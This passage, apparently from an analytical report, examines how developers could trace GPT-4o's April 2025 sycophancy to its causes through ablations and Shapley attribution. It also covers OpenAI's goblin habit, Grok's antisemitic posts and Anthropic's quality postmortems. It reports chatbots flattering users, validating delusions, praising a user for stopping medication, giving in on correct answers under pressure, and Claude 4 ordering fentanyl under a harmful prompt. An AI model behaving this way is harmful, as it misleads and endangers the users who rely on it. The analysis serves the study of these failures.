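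If one strong change is responsible, the ratings add 4.5 to the log-odds of flattery and the other two changes add nothing. If three moderate changes are responsible, each adds 1.5. If the effect is a pure interaction, the log-odds don't change until all three changes are present.

The explanations give the same rates for the old model and the bundle, the only two of these models that ChatGPT users ever had. Testing those two on more prompts would measure the 1.8% and 62.2% rates more precisely but would not help distinguish between the columns. The New York Times reported that OpenAI's teams found they had put too much weight on exchanges users liked, which is close to the column with one strong change. OpenAI's own account best fits the column with three moderate changes, though its phrase "when combined" could also describe an interaction.

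The new system prompt of 27 April adds a little information, because OpenAI ran the new model with different instructions for about a day. OpenAI wrote that it changed the prompt "to mitigate much of the negative impact quickly". Suppose the replacement prompt lowers the log-odds of flattery by 2 in any model that receives it. The bundle's flattery rate would then fall from 62.2% to 18.2%, which would make the old prompt look like the cause even if it had contributed nothing.

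To find out whether the old prompt contributed, someone would have to run both models with both prompts. OpenAI's 2 May post does not mention which prompt the restored model received. If it received the new one, OpenAI's logs may contain all four combinations, but from different days. By the Monday, many users had read about the flattery and were trying to provoke it, so their messages differed from those of the week before. Testing all four combinations on the same user messages would avoid this problem.

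### The March version as a baseline

The answer also depends on which earlier model is the baseline. In its first statement, OpenAI said the restored version, GG, had "more balanced behavior", while Hill and Valentino-DeVries count GG among the sycophantic versions. Both can be true if GG was more balanced than the April model, HH, but still too flattering. In that case, the April bundle explains only the increase in sycophancy from GG to HH.

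How much that leaves unexplained depends on whether the change is measured in percentage points or log-odds. Suppose an older model had a flattery rate of 1.8%, GG had 7.6% and HH had 62.2%. The April bundle would then account for 55 of the 60 percentage points, but only two thirds of the shift in log-odds. The remaining third would come from the March update, which also combined several changes, so a full explanation would have to separate the effects of those changes too.

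The behaviour may predate GG. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Altman and other company leaders received an influx of puzzling emails in March from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the reporters that this was "new behaviour we hadn't seen before". Hill and Valentino-DeVries do not give more exact dates for the emails, but GG came out only on 27 March, so any from earlier in the month concerned an older model.

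OpenAI could give the same sycophancy test to every GPT-4o version since May 2024, without training anything new. The results would show whether sycophancy jumped in April or had been rising for a year. Yao and colleagues ran a similar comparison across the training stages of open models. In the Tülu 3 family, the model was most likely to give up correct answers under pressure after supervised fine-tuning, and preference training then made this less likely. In the OLMo 2 family, the tendency grew at every stage. Testing saved models can therefore show when a trait changed, but it does not isolate the cause. Yao and colleagues write that their study "cannot say which ingredient of a recipe produces which property".

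### Three ways to divide the blame

Even if OpenAI had all eight models and found the rates in the column for three moderate changes, it would still have to decide how much of the 60-point rise to attribute to the ratings.

One method adds only the ratings to the old model. This raises the sycophancy rate from 1.8% to 7.6%, so the method attributes about 6 points to the ratings. It attributes about the same amount to memory and to data, and the three together account for only 17 points of the rise.

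Another method is to remove one change at a time from the full bundle. Removing the ratings lowers the rate from 62.2% to 26.9%, so they are credited with about 35 points. Memory and data are also credited with about 35 points each, for a total of 106 points when the actual rise was 60. The arithmetic is correct under both methods. Each change has a larger effect in percentage points when the others are already present, so whichever is added last is credited with an effect that partly depends on the others.

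A third possibility is to add the changes one at a time and credit each with the rise it produces. The credits are 6, 19 and 35 points, which do sum to 60. But the ratings get 6 points if they are added first and 35 if added last. In *Why did the distribution change?*, Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues (2021) discuss the same difficulty for businesses that want to know why a figure such as average stock has moved. They warn that the result is "in danger of becoming arbitrary".

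Their solution is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a group among its members. It averages the credit over every possible order. Three changes can arrive in six orders, and the ratings come first in two of them, second in two and last in two. Their share is therefore

⅓ × 5.8 + ⅓ × 19.3 + ⅓ × 35.4 = 20.1 points.

For k changes, the share of change j is

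φ(j) = Σ [ |T|! (k − |T| − 1)! / k! ] × [ v(T and j) − v(T) ]

where T runs over every set of the other changes, |T| is the number of changes in it, and v is the rise in flattery that a set produces. As Budhathoki and colleagues explain, this is the only rule that meets four conditions. The shares sum to the total, changes that always contribute equally get equal shares, a change that never matters gets nothing, and the shares for two added outcomes are the sums of the separate shares.

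The next table applies adding, removing and Shapley's average to all three explanations, in percentage points.

| Method | One strong change | Three moderate changes | Pure interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add one change to the old model | Ratings 60, others 0 | 6 each | 0 each |
| Remove one change from the bundle | Ratings 60, others 0 | 35 each | 60 each |
| Shapley value | Ratings 60, others 0 | 20 each | 20 each |

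The methods agree when one change caused the whole effect. They disagree when the changes caused it together, because they measure different things.

Adding a change by itself shows what would have happened if OpenAI had released it alone. Of the three methods, this is the closest to the tests that OpenAI says it ran on each adjustment. Removing a change from the bundle shows whether the update would have been acceptable without it, which an engineer needs to know to repair the bundle. The Shapley value divides the whole rise among the changes, which is useful when someone needs a single set of figures, but it does not predict how any model would behave. Subtracting the ratings' 20-point share gives a rate of 42%, but the true rate without the ratings is 26.9%. The Shapley shares also can't be used to distinguish three moderate changes from a pure interaction, because they are the same in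 both cases.

Removing one change at a time can also fail to identify the cause. Suppose two changes each add 8 to the log-odds, so that either alone would bring the rate to about 98%. Removing just one then lowers the rate by less than two points, and a developer who tried each in turn would conclude that neither was at fault.

On the log-odds scale, the methods all agree, giving each of the three moderate changes 1.5. A pure interaction remains an interaction on either scale. It therefore makes sense to calculate each change's contribution in log-odds but report harm as a percentage of replies, because users receive replies.

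### The experiments

The most complete design is a factorial experiment, which trains a model for every combination of changes from the same starting point and gives each model the same test. With k changes it needs 2^k models, or 32 for five changes and 1,024 for ten. OpenAI named three changes and wrote that there were others, so eight models is the minimum. *Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution* (2024) describes the same trade-off for statistical estimates. Shapley values require a result for every combination, while crediting the changes in one fixed order requires only about as many results as there are changes.

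OpenAI may already have had most of the eight models. It had GG and HH, and it wrote in its post that developers usually test adjustments independently before combining them. If it trained and kept a model for each of the three changes, it had five of the eight and lacked only the three that combine two changes. Testing the saved models for sycophancy would need no new training. If the model with only the ratings flattered people in 62% of replies, the ratings would probably be the cause. If all three single-change models stayed close to 1.8%, the changes must have interacted, though the five results could not show which ones did.

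This might not work, because the separate tests may have used shorter training runs or an older recipe, and OpenAI may not have saved the models. GG is also an imperfect stand-in for the model with no changes, because each update involves new post-training. A strict comparison would therefore rerun the old recipe alongside the new ones.

OpenAI could learn a good deal from just two extra models, HH retrained once without the rating signal and once without the memory change. In the example, their rates would be 1.8% and 62.2% respectively if the ratings were solely responsible, 26.9% each if all three changes had moderate effects, and 1.8% each if the cause were an interaction among all three. The main ambiguity is that an interaction between ratings and memory alone would also produce 1.8% twice. A third model, retrained without the fresher data, would distinguish the two kinds of interaction.

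With three changes, a half-size design of four models would save money, but it would mix up the effect of each change with the interaction of the other two. The standard version has one model for each single change and one for the bundle. The developer would estimate the effect of the ratings by comparing the two models that have them with the two that do not. Suppose the ratings do nothing, and memory and data together cause the whole rise. The models with the ratings have flattery rates of 1.8% and 62.2%, an average of 32%, while both models without them have rates of 1.8%. The ratings therefore appear to add 30 points, as do memory and data. If the developer used the other four models instead (the old model and the three pairs), the ratings would appear to reduce flattery by 30 points. OpenAI's explanation is about changes acting in combination, so a half-size design is unsuitable for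 testing it.

Shortcuts for longer lists have the same limitation. Sixteen models can screen ten changes if interactions are negligible. Programmers looking for a fault often remove half of the recent changes, check whether the fault persists, and halve again. This method would find a single responsible change among eight with three extra models. But if the trait appears only when two changes are combined, and they end up in different halves, neither half will produce it.

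Developers would also have to repeat the runs, because training the same recipe twice produces different models. The prompts come in a different order, and the model writes different replies. Suppose the log-odds of flattery typically vary by 0.5 between runs of one recipe. With eight models, the effect of the ratings is the average of four models minus the average of the other four, with a typical error of about 0.35. The three-way interaction is the amount by which the bundle exceeds what the other seven models predict. Calculating it means adding and subtracting all eight results, so its typical error is about 1.4, four times as large. Training each recipe three times would reduce that to about 0.8 but would take 24 models. The test prompts would add much less error, since a thousand of them would measure a rate of 7.6% to within about a percentage point.

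A final difficulty is that removing a reward signal also increases the weight of the others. If the user ratings had 20% of the total weight, removing them would return that 20% to the other signals, including the primary one. Flattery might then fall because the ratings had been rewarding it, or because the primary signal had regained its influence. The developer could separate these effects with a placebo, replacing the ratings with a signal that gives every reply the same score and keeping the weight at 20%. A constant score cannot favour flattery, so any rise in flattery compared with the model trained without the ratings would come from the weakening of the other signals.

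### A real ablation

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment of this kind on sycophancy in OLMo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model whose training data are public. The researchers asked the model 1,000 factual questions that it could answer correctly, objected to each answer in 11 different wordings, and counted how often it switched to a wrong one. It switched 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% after the next stage, in which it learned from pairs of preferred and rejected replies.

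Those pairs also bundled two kinds of data. In one half, the preferred reply always came from a large model, Qwen3-32B, and the rejected one from a very small model in the same family, Qwen3-0.6B. In the other half, GPT-4.1 judged replies from a pool of 23 models. Blank and colleagues retrained OLMo 3 on each half separately. The Qwen half raised the rate to 35%, more than the full mixture did. The GPT-judged half produced less than 50% of the full mixture's increase.

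Together with the model before this stage and the model trained on the full mixture, these results come close to a complete factorial experiment with two changes. The Qwen data alone added 23 points, the judged data alone added up to 10, and the two together added only 20. The combined effect was smaller than the sum of the separate effects, whereas in the invented example it is far larger. This may be partly because mixing the halves dilutes each of them. Nobody could have calculated the combined result from the separate tests.

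Blank and colleagues could also explain why the Qwen half had such an effect. The large Qwen model gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as the small one, and OLMo 3 seems to have learned this difference. When the researchers reversed the labels, so that the small model's replies were preferred, the rate at which OLMo 3 gave in fell to 0.6%.

None of this was visible in the data. Only 4% of the examples were conversations of more than one turn. A search found just 11 in which a user made a factual correction, and the model caved in none of them. Removing up to 60,000 of the most suspicious examples had little effect. This matters because OpenAI's teams reportedly found the cause by examining the ingredients of HH. Inspection may well reveal a reward weight that is too high, but it could easily miss a trait that comes from thousands of harmless-looking examples.

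The experiment tested only agreement under pressure in one small model, and its bundle was a dataset rather than a set of reward signals and features. But it shows that this kind of ablation is feasible, at least for researchers who have the training recipe.

### Tests that need no new training

A developer can answer some of the questions about April more easily, by scoring matched replies with each reward signal to see which signals favour flattery. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* to test public reward models and general-purpose chatbots acting as judges. They wrote 100 questions containing an opinion, such as whether modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. A language model rewrote an ordinary answer to each question so that it agreed excessively with the user. The model then rewrote the flattering answer into a neutral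 one, so that both answers in the pair were model rewrites and differed mainly in flattery.

Human raters chose the flattering version about half the time, and the reward models chose it at a similar rate. The chatbots used as judges, including GPT-4o, chose it about 75–85% of the time. If OpenAI used an AI judge for any of its signals, that signal would be worth testing along with the user ratings, since it could have encouraged flattery while appearing to measure something else.

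Applying the method to the April update would test OpenAI's claim that its primary reward signal had been holding sycophancy in check. If the claim is right, that signal should score the candid reply above the flattering one. Suppose it does so by 0.1, while the rating signal scores the flattering reply higher by 0.3. Suppose also that the weights changed as in the earlier example, with the primary signal falling from 60% to 48% when the ratings took 20%, and that the remaining signals are neutral. Before the update, the flattering reply's total reward would have been 0.06 lower than the candid one's. Afterwards it would have been 0.012 higher, because the ratings added 0.06 and the primary signal subtracted only 0.048. The ratings account for 0.06 of the total change of 0.072, and the primary signal's lower weight accounts for the other 0.012. OpenAI could do this calculation with its real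 scores and weights in far less time than a training run takes.

Such a test covers only the reward, so it cannot detect an effect of new fine-tuning data. Its predictions may also fail if the model learns to write replies unlike any in the prepared pairs.

Testing the effects of memory and prompts also takes little compute because it requires no training. OpenAI could run GG and HH with the old and new system prompts, each with and without a user's stored facts, for a total of eight conditions. If HH flattered almost as much as before with no memory and a neutral prompt, the main cause must be its training. If it flattered only when it had personal facts about the user, the memory change would be a much more likely cause, although OpenAI would still need a retrained model to confirm it.

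### The case for bundling

Bundling has advantages. Every launch requires a post-training run, offline tests, safety checks, many hours of experts talking to the model and a trial on users, and most of this work is the same for one change as for five. If OpenAI had released the three named changes separately, four weeks apart like the March and April updates, the last would have come out about two months after the first. Users would also have had to adjust to a slightly different assistant each time.

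Separate releases don't guarantee a warning either. In the example with three moderate changes, the rate would go from 1.8% to 7.6%, then 26.9%, then 62.2%. A company that measured flattery at each step would probably stop after the second change, but one that didn't might notice nothing until the third.

These are arguments against releasing changes separately, but a developer can find out which change caused a problem without doing that. For each change, it can train an extra model that includes all the others, test these models internally, and still release everything at once. It could also postpone this work until something looks wrong.

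The factorial experiment may also have required little extra work, because OpenAI's engineers reportedly made many versions of GPT-4o for the April update anyway. If they had combined the changes systematically, so that each was present in some versions and absent from others, the versions they made to find the best candidate would also have served as part of the experiment. The rejected versions might still be useful for this if OpenAI kept them and recorded what went into each.

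Because OpenAI didn't know which change was responsible, it couldn't make a targeted repair and withdrew the whole update, including any real gains HH had made in science and in saving memories. If the ratings had caused all of the sycophancy, retraining without them would have kept the rest of the update.

### Did flattery bring the other problems with it?

The calculations so far have treated sycophancy as one quantity. The April model also reinforced anger, encouraged impulsive decisions, and praised a user for stopping medication. Some of these behaviors may have been hitchhiking traits, as sycophancy itself may be when developers select for warmth.

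The restored March version is a clear example of bundling at the level of the release. Its sycophancy stayed in service along with the gains in mathematics and coding that OpenAI wanted to keep, which can happen even if the sycophancy and the gains are unrelated.

It is harder to determine how flattery relates to the validation of delusions. They may share a mechanism inside the model, so that anything that increases one increases the other. They may have separate mechanisms that the same reward strengthens, because users click thumbs-up for both. Or they may have unrelated causes that arrived in the same release. Retraining HH without the rating signal could test for unrelated causes, because in that case flattery would fall but the validation of delusions would not. To tell a shared mechanism from a shared reward, a developer could penalise only flattery during training and see whether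 the validation of delusions also fell.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe ChatGPT as a "yes-man echo chamber" for some people throughout the spring and summer, long after HH was gone, and they found nearly 50 cases of mental health crises during conversations with it. Validation of delusions evidently did not depend on HH alone. But reporters collected these cases and did not measure rates, and GG also had flattery problems, so the cases do not show that flattery and validation of delusions occurred separately.

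Better evidence that forms of sycophancy can be separated comes from studying the internal workings of open models. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) compared agreement with a user's false claim, agreement with a true claim, and exaggerated praise. They used simple arithmetic and factual questions, and independently varied whether the user was right and whether the reply contained praise. They recorded the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes at each layer, as it processed each example. For each behaviour, they subtracted the average activations in examples without it from the average in examples with it. Adding this difference to the model's activations as it writes, a technique called steering, should make the behaviour more common.

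Steering a model towards agreement or praise mostly changed only the targeted behaviour, which suggests that the two are separate. In a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, steering towards false agreement changed the rate of false agreement by 16.6 percentage points on average across the layers, while the largest change in another behaviour averaged 1.0. Steering towards praise changed praise by 9.3 points and the other behaviours by at most 0.4. The separation was weaker in Llama 3.1 8B, where praise changed by 38.8 points and another behaviour by 7.9. On a benchmark of longer conversations, steering the Qwen model towards false agreement made it give in earlier but left its praise unchanged.

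This makes a single sycophancy mechanism unlikely in those models, but it does not settle the April case. Vennemeyer and colleagues did not test GPT-4o, their examples of praise were artificial, and they did not study emotional validation, which is probably closer to what happened with the user who stopped taking medication. Steering also changes one behaviour deliberately, while training on user ratings rewards whatever users like, so it can strengthen two separate mechanisms together if users approve of both.

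The degree of separation also varies between models. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, trained a simple detector to recognise from a model's activations when it was giving in on a question of fact, then tested the detector on cases where the model gave in on a matter of opinion. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the detector for Google's Gemma 3 12B scored 0.98 on facts and 0.91 on opinions, while the one for Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.91 and 0.61. Factual and opinion sycophancy therefore seem to be nearly the same inside Gemma but largely different inside Llama. Only OpenAI can run this test on GPT-4o, because it requires access to the model's activations.

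An experiment on the April update should therefore score each form of sycophancy separately, and the choice of test would affect the result. Yao and colleagues found that post-trained models followed a user's wrong suggestion on 12–52% of the questions they knew when the user included it with the question, but on 61–100% when the user made it after the model had answered. *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 praised users excessively in 41.9% of replies about moral reasoning and in 0.3% of replies about chemistry. It also found that an AI judge detected excessive praise poorly when given a general instruction. The paper's own method, which compares the praise in a reply with the quality of the user's contribution and the ability expected of that user, matched human judgements much better.

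Scoring each trait separately in the eight models could show whether the traits had a common source. Suppose the model with only the rating signal praised weak business plans but still questioned a user who claimed to be receiving messages from spirits, while the model with only the memory change did the reverse. The two problems would then have had different causes, and removing the rating signal would have fixed only the first.

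## How have developers traced other unwanted traits to their causes?

Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures more and more often, mostly in metaphors. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman's ChatGPT Couldn't Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) lists phrases that users reported, such as "sensible little goblin". In April 2026, a year after the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI traced the habit to one reward signal in *Where the goblins came from* (2026). It also published some of the measurements behind that conclusion, which it had not done for sycophancy.

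### Counting goblins

The investigation began after users complained that GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI started checking the model's replies for particular verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had come across a few goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time. It did not give the starting rates, so both words may still have been rare after the increase.

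A few months later, staff and users noticed a bigger increase with GPT-5.4. This time OpenAI found that mentions of the creatures were concentrated in conversations where users had chosen ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, which had a system prompt that called for playful language and an interest in the strangeness of the world. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

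A gap that large narrows the search for the cause but does not identify it. People who choose a nerdy chatbot may ask more often about fantasy games, and the prompt itself encourages whimsy. OpenAI wrote that the prompt "partially explained" the quirk. Because the mentions seemed to increase from one release to the next, the company also suspected the training that teaches its models to follow personality instructions.

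Researchers then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to examine how reward signals had scored the model's replies during reinforcement learning. They compared replies containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with replies to the same task that contained neither word. The signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score replies with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets they audited.

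This comparison comes close to directly measuring the covariance discussed earlier between a trait and the reward it earns. OpenAI wrote that it had unknowingly given high rewards to metaphors with creatures. The comparison cannot show whether the word itself earned the extra reward or whether playful replies earned it and happened to contain more goblins, in which case the goblins would be a hitchhiking trait. Scoring the same replies again with "goblin" replaced by a duller word would show which explanation is right. OpenAI did not publish the size of the difference or the number of datasets. Mother Jones described the scores as rankings by human evaluators, but OpenAI did not say whether people or a model had produced them.

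### Why the goblins spread

OpenAI had applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet a third of the mentions came from other conversations. To find out why, the company tracked the rate of mentions during training with and without the prompt. Both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. In an invented example, if mentions rose from 10 to 30 per thousand replies with the prompt, they rose from about 1 to 3 without it. For a rare word, equal proportional increases are nearly equal shifts in log-odds, as one would expect if the training had changed a single tendency that affects every conversation.

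OpenAI inferred that the habit had transferred from the Nerdy training. The two rates rose together, which supports this, but something else in the same training could have raised both. Retraining the model without the Nerdy reward would be a stronger test, but OpenAI did not report doing this.

OpenAI also described a loop that could spread the habit further. The reward favours playful replies, some of those replies contain creatures, and the model writes about creatures more often. Developers then reuse the model's replies as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which makes it more likely still to mention them. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin", along with suspicious numbers of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs were legitimate.)

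OpenAI found the words in the data but did not show how many of those examples came from the Nerdy training, or how much they changed GPT-5.5. The model's behaviour fits the explanation, since GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality but still mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did. Flattery could have passed from the March version of GPT-4o to the April one in the same way.

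OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. It also removed the reward signal and filtered examples with creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5, however, had started training before the company found the cause. When employees noticed the goblins while testing it in Codex, OpenAI added a prompt instruction that, as quoted by Mother Jones, begins "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons". Because OpenAI bundled the reward and data changes, a later model that stops mentioning goblins will not by itself show which change was responsible.

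OpenAI's explanation covers only the creatures, not the overfamiliar manner that had prompted the first complaints. That manner is closer to sycophancy and much harder to find with a word search.

### Testing Grok's prompt line by line

In July 2025 the version of xAI's chatbot Grok that replies to people who mention it on the social network X had a much more serious failure. On 8 July the bot, made by Elon Musk's company, posted antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler, and at one point called itself "MechaHitler", according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). A few days later xAI said that a code update late on 7 July had accidentally added old instructions to the bot's prompt, where they remained active for 16 hours. The company said the underlying language model had not caused the failure.

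xAI therefore had only a short piece of text to search. A copy of its statement on *Groks instructies* lists eleven added instructions. xAI said it had run "multiple ablations and experiments" and found three of them responsible. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, another to reflect the tone and context of the post, and the third to reply like a human and keep the conversation engaging. xAI concluded that these lines made the bot put engagement ahead of its values and reinforce the leanings already in a thread, including hate speech.

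Because prompt tests need no training, xAI could in principle have tried all 2,048 combinations of the eleven lines. After deleting the whole set, xAI simulated the posts and threads that had provoked the offensive replies to check that the problem was gone. But it published no rates of offensive replies, so readers cannot tell how much each line contributed or whether any of the three would have done harm alone.

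As with GPT-4o, several changes made at about the same time make it hard for outsiders to check xAI's account of what went wrong with Grok. PolitiFact, citing The Verge, reported that xAI had edited Grok's public instructions over the 4 July weekend, telling it to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Fortune (2025) dated the edit to Monday 7 July, which would be the same day as the faulty update. After the posts, xAI removed the permission to be politically incorrect from Grok 3, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views*. Grok 4 replaced Grok 3 on 9 July. xAI could test the old instructions and the public edit separately, but it did not say whether it had.

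Willison also noticed that the line about offending politically correct people was missing from the prompt history xAI had published, so outsiders had to take the company's word that the bot had received it. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, the New York Times repeated its questions after successive revisions to Grok's instructions, and by 11 July the answers to more than half of them had shifted to the right. That supports the general claim that prompt lines can change a chatbot's politics, but it does not test the three lines xAI blamed.

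The instruction to reflect a post's tone resembles the line in ChatGPT's old prompt about matching the user's vibe, which OpenAI said had not caused the sycophancy. Both companies could be right, since the two models differ. But if xAI's result is correct, tone-matching is a more plausible contributor to the GPT-4o episode than OpenAI's short denial suggests.

### Overlapping faults at Anthropic

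Anthropic's two accounts are useful for comparison because several causes were active at once. In August 2025, users began to complain that its Claude models were giving worse answers. In *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), Anthropic blamed three faults in the systems that run the models:

- From 5 August, a routing error sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of that model's requests at first. A routine change in how Anthropic balanced the load on 29 August increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour.
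- From 25 August, a misconfiguration on servers using Google's TPU chips occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies, or obvious syntax errors into code.
- In late August, new code for choosing the next token triggered a hidden bug in the software that prepares programs for those chips.

Some users got bad answers while others saw nothing wrong, and the complaints did not point to any one cause. Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Its privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. When complaints jumped on 29 August, the engineers did not immediately connect them with the change made that day.

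The differences that made the complaints confusing also helped investigators who knew what to look for. Thai characters in an English answer are easy to detect. The two TPU faults did not affect Claude on other companies' platforms, which pointed to Anthropic's own servers. Most importantly, Anthropic had introduced the faults in separate deployments, so it could reverse them separately, on different days in September. OpenAI could not remove a single change from the April model in this way.

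Anthropic confirmed the token-selection bug on Claude Haiku 3.5 and believed it might also have affected Sonnet 4, but could not reproduce it there. It reversed the change on Sonnet 4 anyway, which was a sensible way to protect users but could not confirm the cause.

The token-selection fault is also an example of an interaction. In December 2024, engineers found that the system sometimes dropped the most probable token, and they added a workaround. In August 2025 they fixed what they believed was the underlying problem and removed the workaround. This exposed a different bug, in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens, which the workaround had mostly hidden. Removing the workaround would have been safe if the shortcut had worked properly, so a review of either the shortcut or the removal alone could easily have approved it.

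Anthropic had a similar problem in spring 2026 with Claude Code, its programming tool. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* lists three changes. On 4 March the company lowered the default amount of reasoning. On 26 March it released a feature meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions idle for over an hour, but a bug cleared it on every later turn. On 16 April it added a prompt instruction to keep replies short. Each change reached a different group of users on a different schedule, and together they looked like "broad, inconsistent degradation". Two unrelated experiments made the reasoning bug hard to reproduce inside the company, and finding its cause took more than a week.

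The instruction about length is the closest parallel to OpenAI's account of April 2025. Anthropic had tested it for several weeks and seen no decline in its evaluations. Engineers did not measure the effect of individual lines until the later investigation, when they removed lines from the prompt and ran a broader set of evaluations. One of these evaluations showed a 3% drop for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction.

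Anthropic wrote that the instruction had hurt coding quality "in combination with other prompt changes". Its published result shows only that the instruction did harm with the rest of the prompt in place. To show that the combination mattered, Anthropic would also need to test the instruction without the other changes, and it gave no figure for that. A drop on one evaluation among many could also be chance, although finding it in two models makes that less likely.

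Fortune (2026) reported that some customers distrusted the explanation and said the company had dismissed their complaints for weeks. These customers could not rerun the company's internal evaluations, and readers of OpenAI's and xAI's accounts have much the same problem.

### Searches that ended with several causes

OpenAI's Codex team also investigated complaints about declining quality in 2025. The team's report, *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025), blamed "a combination of shifts in behavior over time" and some smaller problems the team had identified, rather than any single large fault. OpenAI had given a similar explanation for GPT-4o six months earlier.

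Investigators who blame a combination of causes can be right, but they can also miss a specific, fixable one. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, the outside developer johnzfitch describes a fault that shipped on 1 October 2025, a month before the team published its findings. The developer reported the cause in January 2026, with benchmarks and a way to reproduce it, and a fix followed the next day. This is one person's account, and it does not establish that the fault explained the earlier complaints, but it does suggest that investigators can miss a cause of this kind.

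Developers sometimes find a cause that explains only part of a problem. *Notes on Claude 4 System Card* quotes Anthropic's report on testing Claude 4 before release, when the models often obeyed system prompts that asked for harm. When one prompt told the model to act as a shopping assistant on the dark web, it placed orders for illegal fentanyl. Anthropic then discovered that it had mistakenly left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts. It did not think this was the sole cause, and it needed several kinds of changes to the fine-tuning to reduce the problem.

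Unlike the prompt and server faults, this problem came from the training recipe, as GPT-4o's sycophancy probably did. After a similar review, OpenAI's teams reportedly blamed the weight given to user ratings. However, Anthropic's experience suggests that one error in a recipe may not account for the whole trait.

### How much of this was possible for GPT-4o?

In the cases with clearer answers, developers had a trait they could count, users or conversations that fell into distinct groups, or a part they could switch off. No case had all three in full.

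| Case | Counting the trait | Groups to compare | Parts the developer could switch off |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's goblins | Easy, with a word search | Personality chosen by the user | The Nerdy prompt; the reward only by retraining |
| Grok | Offensive replies, once someone read them | Few, beyond before and after the update | Every added instruction |
| Claude, 2025 | Easy for stray characters, hard for general quality | Model, type of server and date | Each deployment |
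| Claude Code, 2026 | Hard, and evaluations missed it at first | Product version, settings and idle sessions | Each change |
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Hard without a sycophancy test | Users with and without memory | The prompt and memory; the rewards and data only by retraining |

Sycophantic replies from GPT-4o were difficult to count, but it was possible. A search for "genius" would have found the reply about the absurd business idea but missed "I am so proud of you", written to someone who had stopped taking medication. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* argues that sycophancy is not that hard to test for, and the AI grader in the later Meta study supports this. With such a grader, OpenAI could have scored conversations from before and after 24 April, as it later counted mentions of goblins in past conversations.

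Comparing groups of ChatGPT users would have helped test only one suspected cause, memory. Goblins clustered under one personality because OpenAI had applied the reward only there. But thumbs-up clicks came from across ChatGPT, and everyone who used the April model received the same trained weights, so comparing users could not separate the effect of the rating signal from that of the fresher data. Memory did vary, since some users had switched it off and others had nothing stored. If flattery had risen just as much among them, stored facts could not have been the main cause. OpenAI's comment that memory worsened sycophancy "in some cases" may come from a comparison like this, though OpenAI did not say how it knew.

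OpenAI also had more time to investigate the goblin habit. It first measured the habit in November 2025 and published its explanation in April 2026. It could compare several releases because the habit gave it no reason to withdraw a model. By contrast, it withdrew the April 2025 GPT-4o update within days and published its longer explanation the same week.

OpenAI found the Nerdy reward by comparing scores for existing replies, without retraining anything. The April training run must also have produced many replies to the same prompts, some more flattering than others. A grader could have sorted them by how flattering they were, as the word search sorted replies by whether they mentioned goblins. If OpenAI kept those replies and the old reward signals, it could still run the same audit. It did not mention the April 2025 update in its post about the goblins.

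## Has OpenAI changed how it tests and releases updates?

In its post of 2 May 2025, OpenAI made six promises about future ChatGPT updates:

- Problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, can block a launch, even if the only evidence is a rough measurement or the testers' opinion and the A/B test looks good.
- In some cases, users who volunteer will try a new model in an "alpha" phase before release.
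- Hands-on testing will count for more in the final decision.
- Offline evaluations and A/B tests will improve, and the launch process will include tests for sycophancy.
- OpenAI will test more thoroughly whether its models follow the Model Spec.
- OpenAI will announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

All six promises concern the finished model. OpenAI did not promise to release changes separately, to retrain a bundled model with one change left out, or to publish the results of such ablations. Keeping all six promises would make OpenAI more likely to catch the next sycophantic update before launch, but would not help it identify which change had caused the problem.

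### Sycophancy scores

Three months later, OpenAI launched GPT-5 as the successor to GPT-4o. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report published with the model, describes two measurements of sycophancy. The offline evaluation used a fixed set of messages that resembled real ChatGPT traffic and could provoke a bad reply. Lower scores are better, and the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast everyday model 0.052 and its slower reasoning model 0.040. The online measurement used a random sample of replies from early A/B tests. The everyday model was sycophantic 69% less often than GPT-4o with free users and 75% less often with paying users.

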